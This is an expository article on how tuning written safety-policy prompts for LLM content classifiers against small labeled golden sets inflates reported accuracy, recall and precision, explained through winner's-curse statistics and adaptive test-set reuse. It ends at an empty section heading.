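# How tuning safety rules on a small labeled set inflates reported classifier accuracy

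## How safety policies are tuned against labeled examples

A safety classifier labels content as violating or not violating a safety policy. Social platforms run safety classifiers on posts and comments, and AI companies run them on users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. In the past few years, many teams have started building them by writing the policy in plain language and giving it to a large language model as instructions. To check that the model applies the policy as intended, the teams compare its decisions with expert labels on a small set of examples, reword the policy where the two disagree, and compare again. If they then report the final rate of agreement as the classifier's accuracy, the figure will usually be too high, because they chose the wording partly for getting those examples right.

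### Trained classifiers and policy prompts

In the older way of building a safety classifier, policy staff write guidelines, annotators apply them to thousands of items, and engineers train a model on the labeled items. As OpenAI pointed out in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such a classifier is never given the policy. It learns whatever the items labeled unsafe have in common, and it must be retrained when the policy changes.

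A policy prompt is a written safety policy given to a language model as instructions for classifying content. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of freely downloadable models, for this use. Each model takes the policy and one piece of content as input and outputs a decision and its reasoning. A video game forum, for example, can write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and start classifying without collecting any training data. OpenAI recommends the approach for new or fast-changing harms, for nuanced subjects, and for developers with too few samples to train a classifier. It also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

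Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper from Spotify, argued that replacing a large labeled dataset with a prompt removes redundancy. One annotator's misreading matters little among thousands of labels, but small choices of wording in a prompt directly affect the decisions. They tested this on 2,115 requests for music playlists that moderators had labeled, using GPT-4o-mini and several versions of one policy with nearly the same meaning. A version with bullet points and sections scored highest and a wordy one lowest. Two others, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, reached 78.9% and 79.0% accuracy but produced different decisions on some items. *Case as Judge* (2026) raises the same problem for platforms that update their policies, since a minor rewording can change the decision on content that has not changed.

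A team can't tell how well a policy prompt will work by reading it, so the team has to test it on examples with known answers.

### The loop

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a procedure for tuning a policy against labeled examples. Policy experts first label a small number of examples according to the policy. These form a golden set, whose labels the team treats as correct. GPT-4 then labels the same examples from the policy text, without seeing the experts' answers. Next, the experts examine the discrepancies, ask the model for the reasoning behind its labels, look for ambiguity in the definitions and clarify the policy. They repeat the last two steps "until we are satisfied with the policy quality".

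In an invented example from the game forum, the rule bans posts that help players cheat. One post, which the experts labeled harmless, warns others about a fake cheat program that steals passwords. The model flags it and, in its reasoning, cites the program's name and the download steps in the post. The experts notice that their rule doesn't cover warnings, so they add an exception for posts that discourage cheating. On the next run the warning passes, but so does a post that opens with "don't do this" and then explains exactly how to cheat, and they add another clause.

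Both clauses improve the policy. But each responds to one particular post, and the experts could write it only because they had item-level feedback, meaning they saw which examples the model got wrong and not just the overall score. OpenAI did say that people would need to monitor and validate the results, but none of the three steps tests the finished policy on examples that weren't used to develop it.

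Later practice is similar. OpenAI presented gpt-oss-safeguard as convenient partly because developers can "iteratively revise policies to increase performance", and it supplies a prompting guide with a sample policy and golden set. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* introduced ready-made policy prompts for products that teenagers use. The prompts cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI called them a starting point and encouraged developers to adapt them.

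In the instructions for its *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, OpenAI asks developers to run a policy's validation set before shipping any change to its prompt. Each policy has its own set of examples, which OpenAI intends for both "prompt iteration and regression testing". Regression testing means rerunning old cases to check that an edit has broken nothing, and a fixed set works well for that. But after a developer has made ten edits and kept the ones that raised the score on that set, the score is a weaker guide to how the policy will do on new content.

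Large platforms work in a similar way. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed golden set on which engineers repeatedly test and modify a prompt. A team can decide in advance that the prompt is ready for production when it reaches a certain score, such as 5% above that of a non-expert human reviewer. This is more disciplined than stopping when satisfied, but the stopping point still depends on the score that the team will quote. Smaller teams are less strict about testing. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2025) interviewed five practitioners who build applications on language models and found that test sets were often informal collections. One practitioner said, "For two months, all I did was tweak and tune prompts."

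### What the loop is good for

The loop is still a reasonable way to write policy. OpenAI claimed in 2023 that it cuts policy development from months to hours. It saves time because a disagreement between the model and an expert often points to a sentence that two careful people could read differently. Under the older method, that sentence might have come to light only after annotators had labeled thousands of items inconsistently.

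Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, turned this into a method for finding unclear wording. They drafted a policy, had a language model reword it without changing its meaning, and had a labeling system built on GPT-4 apply both versions to the same content. They read only the items on which the labels differed, revised the draft to resolve those differences, and repeated the process until agreement between the two versions passed 0.9 on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1. High agreement means that the rule is clear enough to give similar labels when reworded, but it does not show that those labels are the ones the experts want, because both versions can produce the same wrong label.

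Software can also run the loop. In *Promptimizer*, Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025) summarized how automatic prompt optimization usually works. In each round, a program randomly picks a few of the current prompt's mistakes and asks a language model to explain them and propose several edited prompts. The program then scores the candidates on the labeled training examples and keeps the best. They warned that the resulting prompts tend to be long and hard to interpret, and might overfit, meaning that they fit the peculiarities of the examples instead of the rule behind them. In the extreme case, the optimizer adds every misclassified item to the prompt as a worked example. In their own tool, the user reviews the failure patterns and chooses among the edits.

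Automation mostly increases the number of policy wordings tried. A policy expert might test a dozen in an afternoon, while an optimizer or an automated guardrail builder can score hundreds. The best of many scores on the same labeled set is biased upward, even if nobody reads the misclassified examples.

### What the scores measure

Suppose a golden set holds 200 posts, of which the experts labeled 40 as violating, and a policy prompt gives these results:

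| | Model flags the post | Model passes the post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: violating | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Experts: harmless | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 48 | 152 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the labels, here (32 + 144) / 200, or 88%. Recall is the share of violating items that the classifier catches, 32 / 40, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, 16 / 160, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violating, 32 / 48, or 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 73%. It is low whenever either precision or recall is low.

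A useless classifier can still have high accuracy. One that passed every post in this set would score 80% and catch no violations. In Chakrabarti and Willner's tests on harassment, GPT-4o had a precision of 100% and a recall of 17%, meaning that every post it flagged was a violation but it missed five in six violations. Its F1 was 30%.

Scores also depend on how they are defined. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard lists a "multi-policy accuracy" of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller. This measure is strict because the model receives several policies at once, and an item counts as correct only if the decision under every policy matches the golden set. If a model applied five policies, each correctly 86% of the time and independently of the others, it would score about 47%. On two public datasets, where OpenAI used F1, both models scored between 79% and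 83%. OpenAI wrote a short prompt by hand for one dataset and used its internal policies with one adaptation for the other. It does not report how many wordings it tried on either, which a reader would want to know before deciding how far to trust the last point or two.

### Three roles for labeled examples

A set is called "golden" because of who made its labels, but how far a score on it can be trusted depends on what the team has used the set for.

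A development set is a set of labeled examples on which the team may read individual errors and use them to revise the policy. The golden set in OpenAI's 2023 loop is a development set, and so is the growing collection of test cases that Lee and Kahng recommend, where each newly found failure is added to the collection and also prompts a revision. They call it a living test set, and it suits their purpose of helping people state their policy more precisely. A high score on it mainly shows that the policy now handles the problems its writers already know about.

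A team uses a validation set only to choose among candidate policies by their scores, without reading the individual errors. This reveals much less about each example, but the set still influences which policy the team chooses. The team doesn't use a sealed test set to write policies, choose among them or decide when to stop, and scores it only once, at the end. When Chakrabarti and Willner's team evaluated the classifier they had trained, they used content and policy variations held out of training, so that the model could not do well by remembering either.

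A labeled set can change roles while keeping the same name. A developer who runs the teen policy pack's file and looks only at the total is using it for validation. If the developer reads the rows that the model got wrong and rewrites the prompt to fix those errors, the file becomes a development set, and it remains one even if the developer looks only at the total from then on. Pinterest's golden set can't count as sealed while the company uses it to decide when a prompt is finished, however good its labels are.

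### Three reasons a score can mislead

Inflation is the reported score minus the score expected on fresh examples drawn and labeled in the same way. If a tuned prompt scores 94% on its golden set and would average 88% on new posts from the same pool, labeled by the same experts, the inflation is 6 points. A single fresh set gives only an estimate of that average. With 200 fresh posts, the margin of error is about plus or minus 4.5 points, so a measured gap of 6 points could reflect a true gap of 2 or 10.

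The forum's exception for warnings shows how such a gap arises. In a golden set of 100 posts, classifying one more post correctly raises the score by one percentage point. If similar posts make up one in a thousand of the fresh examples, the exception raises the score there by 0.1 points, minus any accuracy lost to new errors it causes.

Distribution shift is a difference between the examples used to evaluate a classifier and those it processes in use, and it can lower a score even if the team never tuned anything. Teams often make golden sets differ from live content on purpose. Tian and colleagues oversample rare content and difficult cases to ensure coverage, and the adult-content set they describe has a balanced mix of violating and harmless items. Violations are much rarer in live content. Wang and her co-authors cite estimates that hate speech makes up less than 2% of posts on Twitter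 and that about 6% of Reddit comments break a broad set of norms.

Precision can fall sharply when violations are rare. Suppose the classifier in the table, with the same recall of 80% and false positive rate of 10%, reviews 10,000 posts, of which 100 are violating. It catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 990 harmless posts, so precision falls from 67% to 7.5%, while accuracy rises slightly, to 90%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example from Pinterest. When one view in a thousand involves a violation, a false positive rate of only 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. Pinterest's engineers therefore tune prompts to reduce the false positive rate while keeping recall above a set floor.

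Wrong labels are a separate problem because they can make the score too low or too high. If 5% of the labels in a golden set are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 95%, while one tuned to reproduce every label scores 100% despite being wrong on 5% of the items. Agreement among labelers offers some protection, but Tian and colleagues note that labelers can be consistent and still share the same misreading of the policy. A policy writer who changes a rule to match a mislabeled post raises the score on the golden set but makes the rule worse for new content.

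The gap between a reported score and true performance in use is the sum of these parts. Suppose the prompt in the example scores 94% on the golden set, 88% on fresh posts from the same pool, and 81% on a sample of live traffic labeled by the same experts. After a second panel corrects the labels on the live sample, the score rises to 83%. The total gap of 11 points is 6 points of inflation plus 7 of distribution shift, minus 2 because some of the classifier's apparent mistakes were errors in the experts' labels.

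Few teams collect all four numbers. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues send a random subsample of each day's content to human reviewers after launch and also retest the classifier on refreshed golden sets. The daily sample is a better measure of current performance. But live content is newer than the golden set and has a different mix, so if the score drops from 94% at launch to 81% in the first week, the team can't tell from the drop alone how much of it is due to inflation. To measure that, they need fresh examples from the pool that supplied the golden set, labeled by the same people under the same instructions.

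## How choosing the best of many rules raises the score

Suppose the game forum's moderators write 20 policy prompts, score all of them on the same 100 labeled posts, and report the highest score. They finish writing before they see any results, so no prompt is revised in response to them. Suppose also that each prompt would classify 85% of fresh posts correctly. On average, the highest score will still be nearly 92%.

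### The sampling error of one score

A policy with true accuracy p classifies a randomly drawn post correctly with probability p. Over many random samples of n posts, its score averages p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) / n). For p = 0.85 and n = 100, the standard deviation is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points. About two-thirds of the scores fall between 81% and 89%.

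A single policy chosen in advance is about as likely to score too high as too low, so its score is unbiased. With several policies, the highest score is probably too high. Varma and Simon (2006) gave a simple version of this argument in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*. If k equally good policies each have an even chance of scoring too high, and their errors are independent, the chance that the highest score is too high is 1 − (1/2)^k. That is 97% for five policies and almost 100% for 20.

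### The highest of k scores

We can find the size of the bias by writing each policy's score as p plus the score's standard deviation times Z, where Z measures that policy's luck. For moderately large n, Z roughly follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since p and the score's standard deviation are the same for every policy, the policy with the largest Z has the highest score.

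The largest of k values lies below some level z only if all k of them do. For independent values, the probability of that is Φ(z)^k, where Φ(z) is the probability that a single value lies below z. With 20 values, Φ(z)^20 reaches one half at z = 1.82, so the luckiest policy has an even chance of being at least 1.82 standard deviations above its true accuracy. The average of the largest value, c, is slightly higher, at 1.87. The bias is therefore

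bias ≈ c × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the forum's 20 policies, the bias is 1.87 × 3.57 = 6.7 points, so the best score averages 91.7%. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation falls to 1.13 points and the bias to 2.1. The table gives the bias for other numbers of policies, all with a true accuracy of 85%.

| Policies tried | c | Bias on 100 examples | Bias on 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
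| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.0 points | 2.8 points |

The first few alternatives add much of the bias. With 100 examples, going from one policy to five adds 4.2 points, while going from 20 policies to 100 adds only 2.3. Collecting more examples reduces the bias slowly, since halving it takes four times as many.

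A common shortcut replaces c with √(2 ln k), where ln is the natural logarithm. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, warn that this holds only for large k. With four candidates, the shortcut gives 1.67 instead of the correct 1.03, and with 20 it gives 2.45.

Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, avoid the normal approximation by raising the exact binomial probability to the power k. Their formula gives an average best score of 91.3% for the forum's policies, so the approximation is 0.4 points too high. The paper's title comes from a contest to predict 20 flips of a fair coin. Each entrant has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. With 1,000 independent entrants, there is an 18% chance that at least one does, and that person will seem to have invented a way to predict coin flips.

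### The winner's curse

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the prize's value tends to win and pay too much. *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms* (Jensen and Cohen, 2000) traces several known faults of learning algorithms, including overfitting, to the single step of comparing many candidates and keeping the one with the highest score.

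Varma and Simon measured this effect on simulated data with no real difference between the two classes, so no classifier could beat 50% error on new samples. Each dataset had 40 samples, split equally between the classes, with 6,000 random measurements per sample. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data, trains on the rest and scores the held-out part. They kept the settings with the lowest error. That error averaged 37.8% for one kind and 41.7% for the other, but both were wrong half the time on 20,000 new samples. In more than a fifth of the simulated datasets, the reported error was over 20 points too low. Cross-validation is nearly unbiased for settings chosen in advance, so selecting the settings with the lowest error caused the gap.

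On real data the bias is usually smaller. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned two settings of a classifier on 13 benchmark datasets. In one procedure they tuned once on all the data and then cross-validated with those settings. In the other they repeated the tuning inside each round of cross-validation, without the held-out part. The first procedure gave a lower error on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.2 points. In many cases the bias was about as large as the typical difference between competing algorithms, so a researcher could mistake it for an advance.

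### Policies that make the same mistakes

The forum calculation assumes that each policy's luck is independent of the others', which is unrealistic for 20 wordings of one rule given to the same language model. If the golden set contains an obscure joke, the model will probably misclassify it under most of the wordings.

Suppose the correlation between any two policies' errors is 0.8. At 85% accuracy, each policy then gets 15 posts in 100 wrong on average, and any two policies have about 12.5 of those mistakes in common. Each score's sampling error splits into a part common to all the policies and a part specific to one. The common part raises or lowers every score equally, so it can't affect which policy wins, and it averages zero over many samples. Only the specific part contributes to the bias. It accounts for a share 1 − ρ of the variance, where ρ is the correlation, so the formula becomes

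bias ≈ c × √(1 − ρ) × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With ρ = 0.8, √(1 − ρ) is 0.45, and the bias on 100 examples drops from 6.7 points to 3.0.

Møllersen and Holsbø simulated 1,000 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and scored them on 3,000 examples. The best score averaged 91.7% when the classifiers were independent and 91.4% when the correlation between pairs was about 0.36, a value they based on the measured similarity between image classifiers. These results agree closely with this formula, which gives 91.8% and 91.4%.

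Correlation between the wordings' errors makes the best score less biased but not much more reliable. With a correlation of 0.8, the error they share still has a standard deviation of 3.2 points on 100 examples. A golden set that happens to be easy for every wording will inflate all their scores, and comparing the wordings with one another won't reveal it.

### Recall on a few violating items

Recall is measured on only the violating items in a golden set, so the sample is much smaller. Suppose 30 of the forum's labeled posts are violating, and all 20 policies have a true recall of 80%. The standard deviation of a measured recall is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 7.3 points. Multiplying by 1.87 gives a bias of 13.6 points, so a team that picks the policy with the highest measured recall would report a recall of about 94%.

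The normal approximation becomes less accurate here because recall can't exceed 100%, only 20 points above its true value, and with 30 items it moves in steps of 3.3 points. The approximation implies a 6% chance that the best of the 20 policies will catch more than 100% of violations. The exact binomial calculation gives an average best recall of 92.4%, so the bias is still large, at 12.4 points. The team would expect to miss one violation in 13 but would actually miss one in five.

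Møllersen and Holsbø found a similar effect with AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. They simulated 1,000 independent classifiers, each with a true AUC of 0.90, on 3,000 examples, of which only 51 were positive. The best AUC averaged 0.956. With the same number of classifiers and examples and a true accuracy of 0.90, the best accuracy averaged 0.917. They attributed part of the difference to the scarcity of positives.

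### A limit for any fixed list

A team rarely knows how strongly its policies' errors are correlated or how much the policies really differ. It can still calculate a ceiling on the bias. For k policies fixed in advance and any score between 0 and 1 that averages over n independent examples, the expected bias is at most

√(ln k / 2n)

This follows from the upper bound on the bias, σ√(2I / n), that Russo and Zou (2015) proved in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*. Here σ limits how widely the result on a single example can vary, and I is the mutual information between the scores and the choice, which measures how strongly the choice depends on the scores. For results between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2, and for a choice among k policies, I is at most ln k. Substituting these values gives the formula above.

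| Case, with 20 policies | Normal approximation | Exact binomial | General limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 85%, 100 examples | 6.7 points | 6.3 points | 12.2 points |
| Accuracy 85%, 1,000 examples | 2.1 points | about 2.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Recall 80%, 30 violating items | 13.6 points | 12.4 points | 22.3 points |

The limit is nearly twice the calculated bias because it allows for the worst case. It uses the spread of a policy that is right half the time and, in effect, √(2 ln k) in place of c. It doesn't help in the recall example, since a true recall of 80% can't be overstated by more than 20 points. It is more useful for planning. To guarantee a bias below 2 points with 20 policies, a team needs about 3,750 examples. If the team assumes that the policies are independent and all 85% accurate, about 1,100 are enough.

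The limit rises slowly as the list grows. With 100 examples, it is 12.2 points for 20 policies and 17.3 points for 400. But k must count every policy the team could have chosen, including those it scored and discarded, and the list must not depend on the examples. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) note in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that correcting for many tests is easy under those conditions, but that such corrections fail once earlier results influence which candidates come next.

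### When some policies really are better

So far all 20 policies have been equally good, so choosing among them gains nothing and the bias is as large as possible. If one policy is much better than the rest, it will usually score highest regardless of luck, and its score will have little bias. After correcting a simulation error in *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) still found that the expected disappointment with a chosen option shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) likewise describes the bias as worst when there are many close competitors.

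Hu and Tang give a formula for the cases in between. If the policies' true accuracies are also normally distributed, with standard deviation s, and the sampling error has standard deviation e, then on average a share s² / (s² + e²) of the winner's measured lead over the average policy is real, and the rest is luck. The table applies this formula to 20 policies that average 85% accuracy, with independent errors and e = 3.6 points.

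| Standard deviation of true accuracy | Average best score | True accuracy of the chosen policy | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7% | 85.0% | 6.7 points |
| 1 point | 91.9% | 85.5% | 6.4 points |
| 3 points | 93.7% | 88.6% | 5.1 points |
| 5 points | 96.5% | 92.6% | 3.9 points |

In the third row, the team reports 93.7% for a policy whose true accuracy is 88.6%. The reported figure is 5 points too high, but the team was still right to pick the top scorer, because a policy picked at random would average 85%. Correlated errors improve the choice further. With the same 3-point spread and an error correlation of 0.8, the chosen policy's true accuracy averages 89.9%, and the inflation is only 1.4 points.

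Cawley and Talbot chose a classifier's settings using 100 different validation sets of 64 examples each. They wrote that the selection "normally performs well", but that the error on the validation set was strongly biased and should not be used to estimate performance. With 256 examples, the chosen settings clustered more tightly around the best ones. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) note in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* that validation scores serve mainly to rank the candidates, so their absolute values don't matter for the choice.

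Tuning can also choose the wrong setting. Schneider and his co-authors reanalyzed large collections of tuning runs, leaving out those in which tuning had brought almost no real improvement. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the final choice did at least as well on test data as every setting that had led earlier in the run. In about 10%, it did worse than the default setting. Cawley and Talbot found that having more settings to tune could produce a less accurate classifier. On a heart disease dataset with 13 input features, a classifier with a separate adjustable scale for each feature had a test error of 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for a simpler version with one scale for all of them. The classifier with separate scales had scored better on the measure used for tuning.

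An inflated top score can also hide later improvements. In Møllersen and Holsbø's simulation with 1,000 independent classifiers, a new classifier that was truly about one point better than all of them had only a 10% chance of matching their average best score.

In public rankings of language models, correlated errors and real differences between models can make the bias much smaller. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined a ranking of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. If the models were equally good and their errors independent, the formula would put the bias of the top score at about 5 points. Xu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the tasks, ranked the models again, and estimated the bias at 0.9 points, which would lower the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. Across 14 benchmarks, their estimates for first place ranged from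 0.09 to 3.86 points. Even a bias of 0.9 points matters when the top scores are close. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

A team therefore shouldn't simply subtract 6.7 points from its best score. In the simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026), some corrections made the estimate too low when the candidates were nearly tied. When there was a clear winner, the uncorrected score was often the most accurate.

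### False positives when violations are rare

A lower false positive rate is better, so choosing the policy with the lowest measured rate makes the reported rate too low. Suppose each of the forum's 20 policies wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts, and the moderators measure this on 200 harmless posts. If the policies' errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will average 2.4%. In about 40% of such samples, at least one policy will have a measured rate of 2% or less.

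When violations are rare, understating the false positive rate by 3 points greatly inflates the expected precision. Suppose 1% of posts violate the rules and the chosen policy has a recall of 90%. In 10,000 posts, it catches 90 of the 100 violating ones, and the table shows how many of the 9,900 harmless posts it also flags.

| | At the reported rate of 2% | At the true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
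| Violating posts flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 198 | 495 |
| Total flagged | 288 | 585 |
| Precision | 31% | 15% |

Moderators who planned to review 288 flagged posts would have 585 to review, and only about one in seven would be a real violation. If the forum removed flagged posts automatically, it would take down two and a half times as many harmless posts as expected.

How the team chooses a rule determines which numbers become biased. Recall is measured on violating posts and the false positive rate on harmless ones, so luck with one group doesn't affect luck with the other. If the moderators choose from their fixed list by recall alone, the winner's measured recall will be inflated but its measured false positive rate will be unbiased. Pinterest's engineers use both numbers to choose a prompt, reducing the false positive rate while keeping recall above a minimum, so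 both will tend to look better than they are on the examples used for choosing.

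## Why feedback from the same examples makes the error larger

The forum's moderators wrote all 20 policy prompts before they saw any scores. Most teams write one prompt, score it, and use the result to write the next. This is called adaptive reuse, which means using scores or errors from a set to shape new candidates, then scoring those candidates on the same set. A team that works this way can report a more inflated score than the moderators even if it tries fewer prompts.

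### Why a correction for a fixed list fails

A golden set is a fair test of a prompt that the team wrote without it, because posts that suit the prompt are, on average, no more common in the set than in the posts it was sampled from. Suppose the moderators score ten prompts on the set, notice that the two mentioning account trading did best, and write an eleventh with a longer clause on account trading. They would have been less likely to write that clause if the set had contained fewer posts that favor it. Such posts are therefore overrepresented, on average, in the samples that would lead them to the eleventh prompt, and its average score on those samples is too high, even if they never compare it with another prompt.

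The usual guarantee for a group of scores assumes that all k policies were fixed before anyone saw the n examples. In that case, the chance that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k × e^(−2ε²n). Under this formula, keeping 20 scores within 5 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,340 examples, and keeping 400 scores that close takes about 1,940.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) considers an analyst who uses sample averages to estimate m population averages, such as the accuracies of m policies. If the analyst chooses all m quantities before seeing any estimates, the sample size needed for a given precision grows with log m. If the analyst chooses them in light of earlier estimates, the sample size must grow about in proportion to m in the worst case. Going from 20 policies to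 400 could then require 20 times as many examples, instead of 45% more.

A team could extend the correction to count every policy it might have written, but the resulting limit on the bias would be too loose to help. On 100 examples, a score can take 101 values. If each draft depends on the scores so far, there are 101 possible second drafts, 101² possible third drafts, and about 10^18 possible tenth drafts. The general limit on the bias, √(ln k / 2n), is 10.7 points for a fixed list of ten policies and about 46 points for 10^18 policies.

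### An attack that uses only total scores

The worst case is easy to construct. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied machine learning competitions, in which entrants submit lists of predicted labels and see only the share that is correct. They described a way for an entrant to climb the rankings without learning anything about the task. Here is a version of it for 100 yes-or-no labels that the organizer has set by flipping a fair coin:

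1. Submit 100 random lists of labels and record each score.
2. Reverse every label in any list that scored below 50%, so that it now scores above 50%.
3. For each of the 100 items, take a majority vote of the 100 lists.
4. Submit the result of the vote.

A random list gets 50 of the 100 labels right on average, and the actual number typically differs from 50 by about 4. After the reversals, each list therefore gets about 54 right. A single vote with a 54% chance of being right is only slightly better than a guess, but the lists are independent of one another, so the majority of 100 such votes is right about 79% of the time. The final submission therefore scores about 79%, although no method can predict fresh coin flips with more than 50% accuracy.

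The table compares this with simply reporting the best of the random lists.

| Random lists submitted | Average score of the best list | Average score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 60% | 50% |
| 25 | 60% | 66% | 50% |
| 100 | 62% | 79% | 50% |
| 400 | 65% | 94% | 50% |

Going from 100 lists to 400 barely changes the best list's score. But the bias of the majority vote is about 0.32 × √(k / n) for k lists and n labels while k is small compared with n, so quadrupling the number of lists doubles it. Even with 4,000 labels, 100 lists inflate the majority vote's score by 5 points.

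Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, which loses some information and would reach about 71% in this example. They proved that its bias also grows in proportion to √(k / n). They ran it on 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 of them to compute the public score. The public score became strongly biased, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

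Only the last of the 101 submissions is adaptive. The entrant could have fixed the first 100 lists in advance, and each of their scores is unbiased. Dwork and colleagues likewise note that one round of adaptivity is enough to produce a large error. An analyst can ask a long series of fixed questions, use the answers to reconstruct nearly the whole dataset, and then ask one more question whose answer in the sample is far from the truth.

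Yes-or-no labels make this attack especially effective. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves an upper bound on the bias that, when the number of submissions is small compared with the size of the set, falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of classes. A classifier that only decides whether content violates a policy has just two classes, so it does not benefit from this reduction.

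A team that merges every edit that raised the score is doing something similar to submitting random labels. Suppose the forum's moderators test ten small edits, one at a time, on 200 posts. Each edit changes the decision on four posts, a different four each time, and is as likely to break a correct decision as to fix a wrong one, so the edits are worthless. The best edit will still seem to add about 3 correct decisions on balance, or 1.5 percentage points. If the moderators instead merge all the edits that raised the score, and the edits don't interfere with one another, the merged policy gains an average of 7.5 correct decisions on the 200 posts, or nearly 4 points, while its accuracy on new posts stays the same.

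### Seeing which examples were wrong

Policy experts normally see which decisions were wrong as well as the total score. A score on 100 examples carries less than 7 bits, since it can take only 101 values. Item-level feedback on the same examples carries up to 100 bits, one for each decision. If there are only two possible labels, knowing which decisions were wrong reveals every label. An expert could then reach 100% on the second run by adding an exception for each mistake, whereas the voting attack needs hundreds of submissions to get close.

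Experts who write policy in good faith read the mistakes and try to find the rule behind each one, rather than copying out the labels. Some of the resulting edits help with new content and others don't. Suppose the forum's first draft gets 85 of 100 golden posts right, and would do equally well on fresh posts. The moderators read the 15 mistakes and make edits that fix 10 of them. Four of these fixes also work on new content, because each applies to a type of post that makes up about 1% of the forum. The other six correct only the post that prompted them.

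| | Golden set | Fresh posts |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 85% | 85% |
| Four repairs that carry over | +4 points | +4 points |
| Six repairs that do not | +6 points | 0 |
| Final policy | 95% | 89% |

The moderators report 95% for a policy whose true accuracy is about 89%. The policy did improve, but more than half of the gain they measured is inflation. The size of the error depends on the share of repairs that also work on new examples, and the moderators can't learn that share from the golden set, where all ten repairs look equally successful. The number of drafts they scored is almost no help in estimating the error, because they didn't choose a winner from a list of candidates.

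This example favors the team by assuming that the edits cause no new mistakes. Suppose each of the six narrow repairs also misclassifies another 0.2% of fresh posts. True accuracy then falls to 87.8%. There is a 30% chance that the golden set contains none of the newly misclassified posts, in which case the score stays at 95%. If it contains one, the moderators will probably notice the mistake and write another exception.

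### Clarifications and narrow exceptions

Whether a repair also works on new posts depends largely on how general it is. For example, the model wrongly flagged the post warning players about a fake cheat program that steals passwords. One possible edit is "A post helps players cheat only if a reader could use it to cheat." Another is "Allow posts warning that this program steals passwords", with the program's name filled in. Both edits correct the decision and raise the score by the same amount.

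The first edit is a clarification that settles many posts the moderators haven't seen, including the one that opens with "don't do this" and then explains how to cheat. It may be wrong, but other posts can show that. If the clarification affects 2% of posts, a golden set of 200 will contain about four of them. The second edit is a narrow exception. If it affects one post in 10,000, the golden set will almost certainly contain no affected post except the one that prompted it, and the fact that this post now passes is no evidence that the edit is useful elsewhere.

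Experts can often tell the two apart by asking whether they would have accepted the sentence without having seen the post. The distinction isn't always clear, since a real policy needs some exceptions, and a rare kind of post can be important enough to deserve a rule. Such a rule may improve the policy, but the post that inspired it can't be used to measure the improvement.

Automatic optimizers have the same problem. *TextReg* (2026) describes "rule narrowing," in which optimized prompts accumulate rules that reduce errors on the training examples but apply to few other inputs.

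*SAGE* (2026) describes an optimizer that is instructed to address specific errors with each addition and to keep all existing rules. On FiNER, a financial labeling task, its prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens as it added rules for telling similar labels apart, and transferred poorly to test data. The prompts from two other optimizers leveled off at about 3,000 tokens. On AppWorld, where software agents carry out tasks in everyday apps, the same method produced the shortest prompts, at about 1,500 tokens, because its analysis of the errors identified a specific fix. Reading individual errors can therefore lead to either a compact rule or a long list of exceptions, depending on whether the errors have a common cause.

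### Limits based on information

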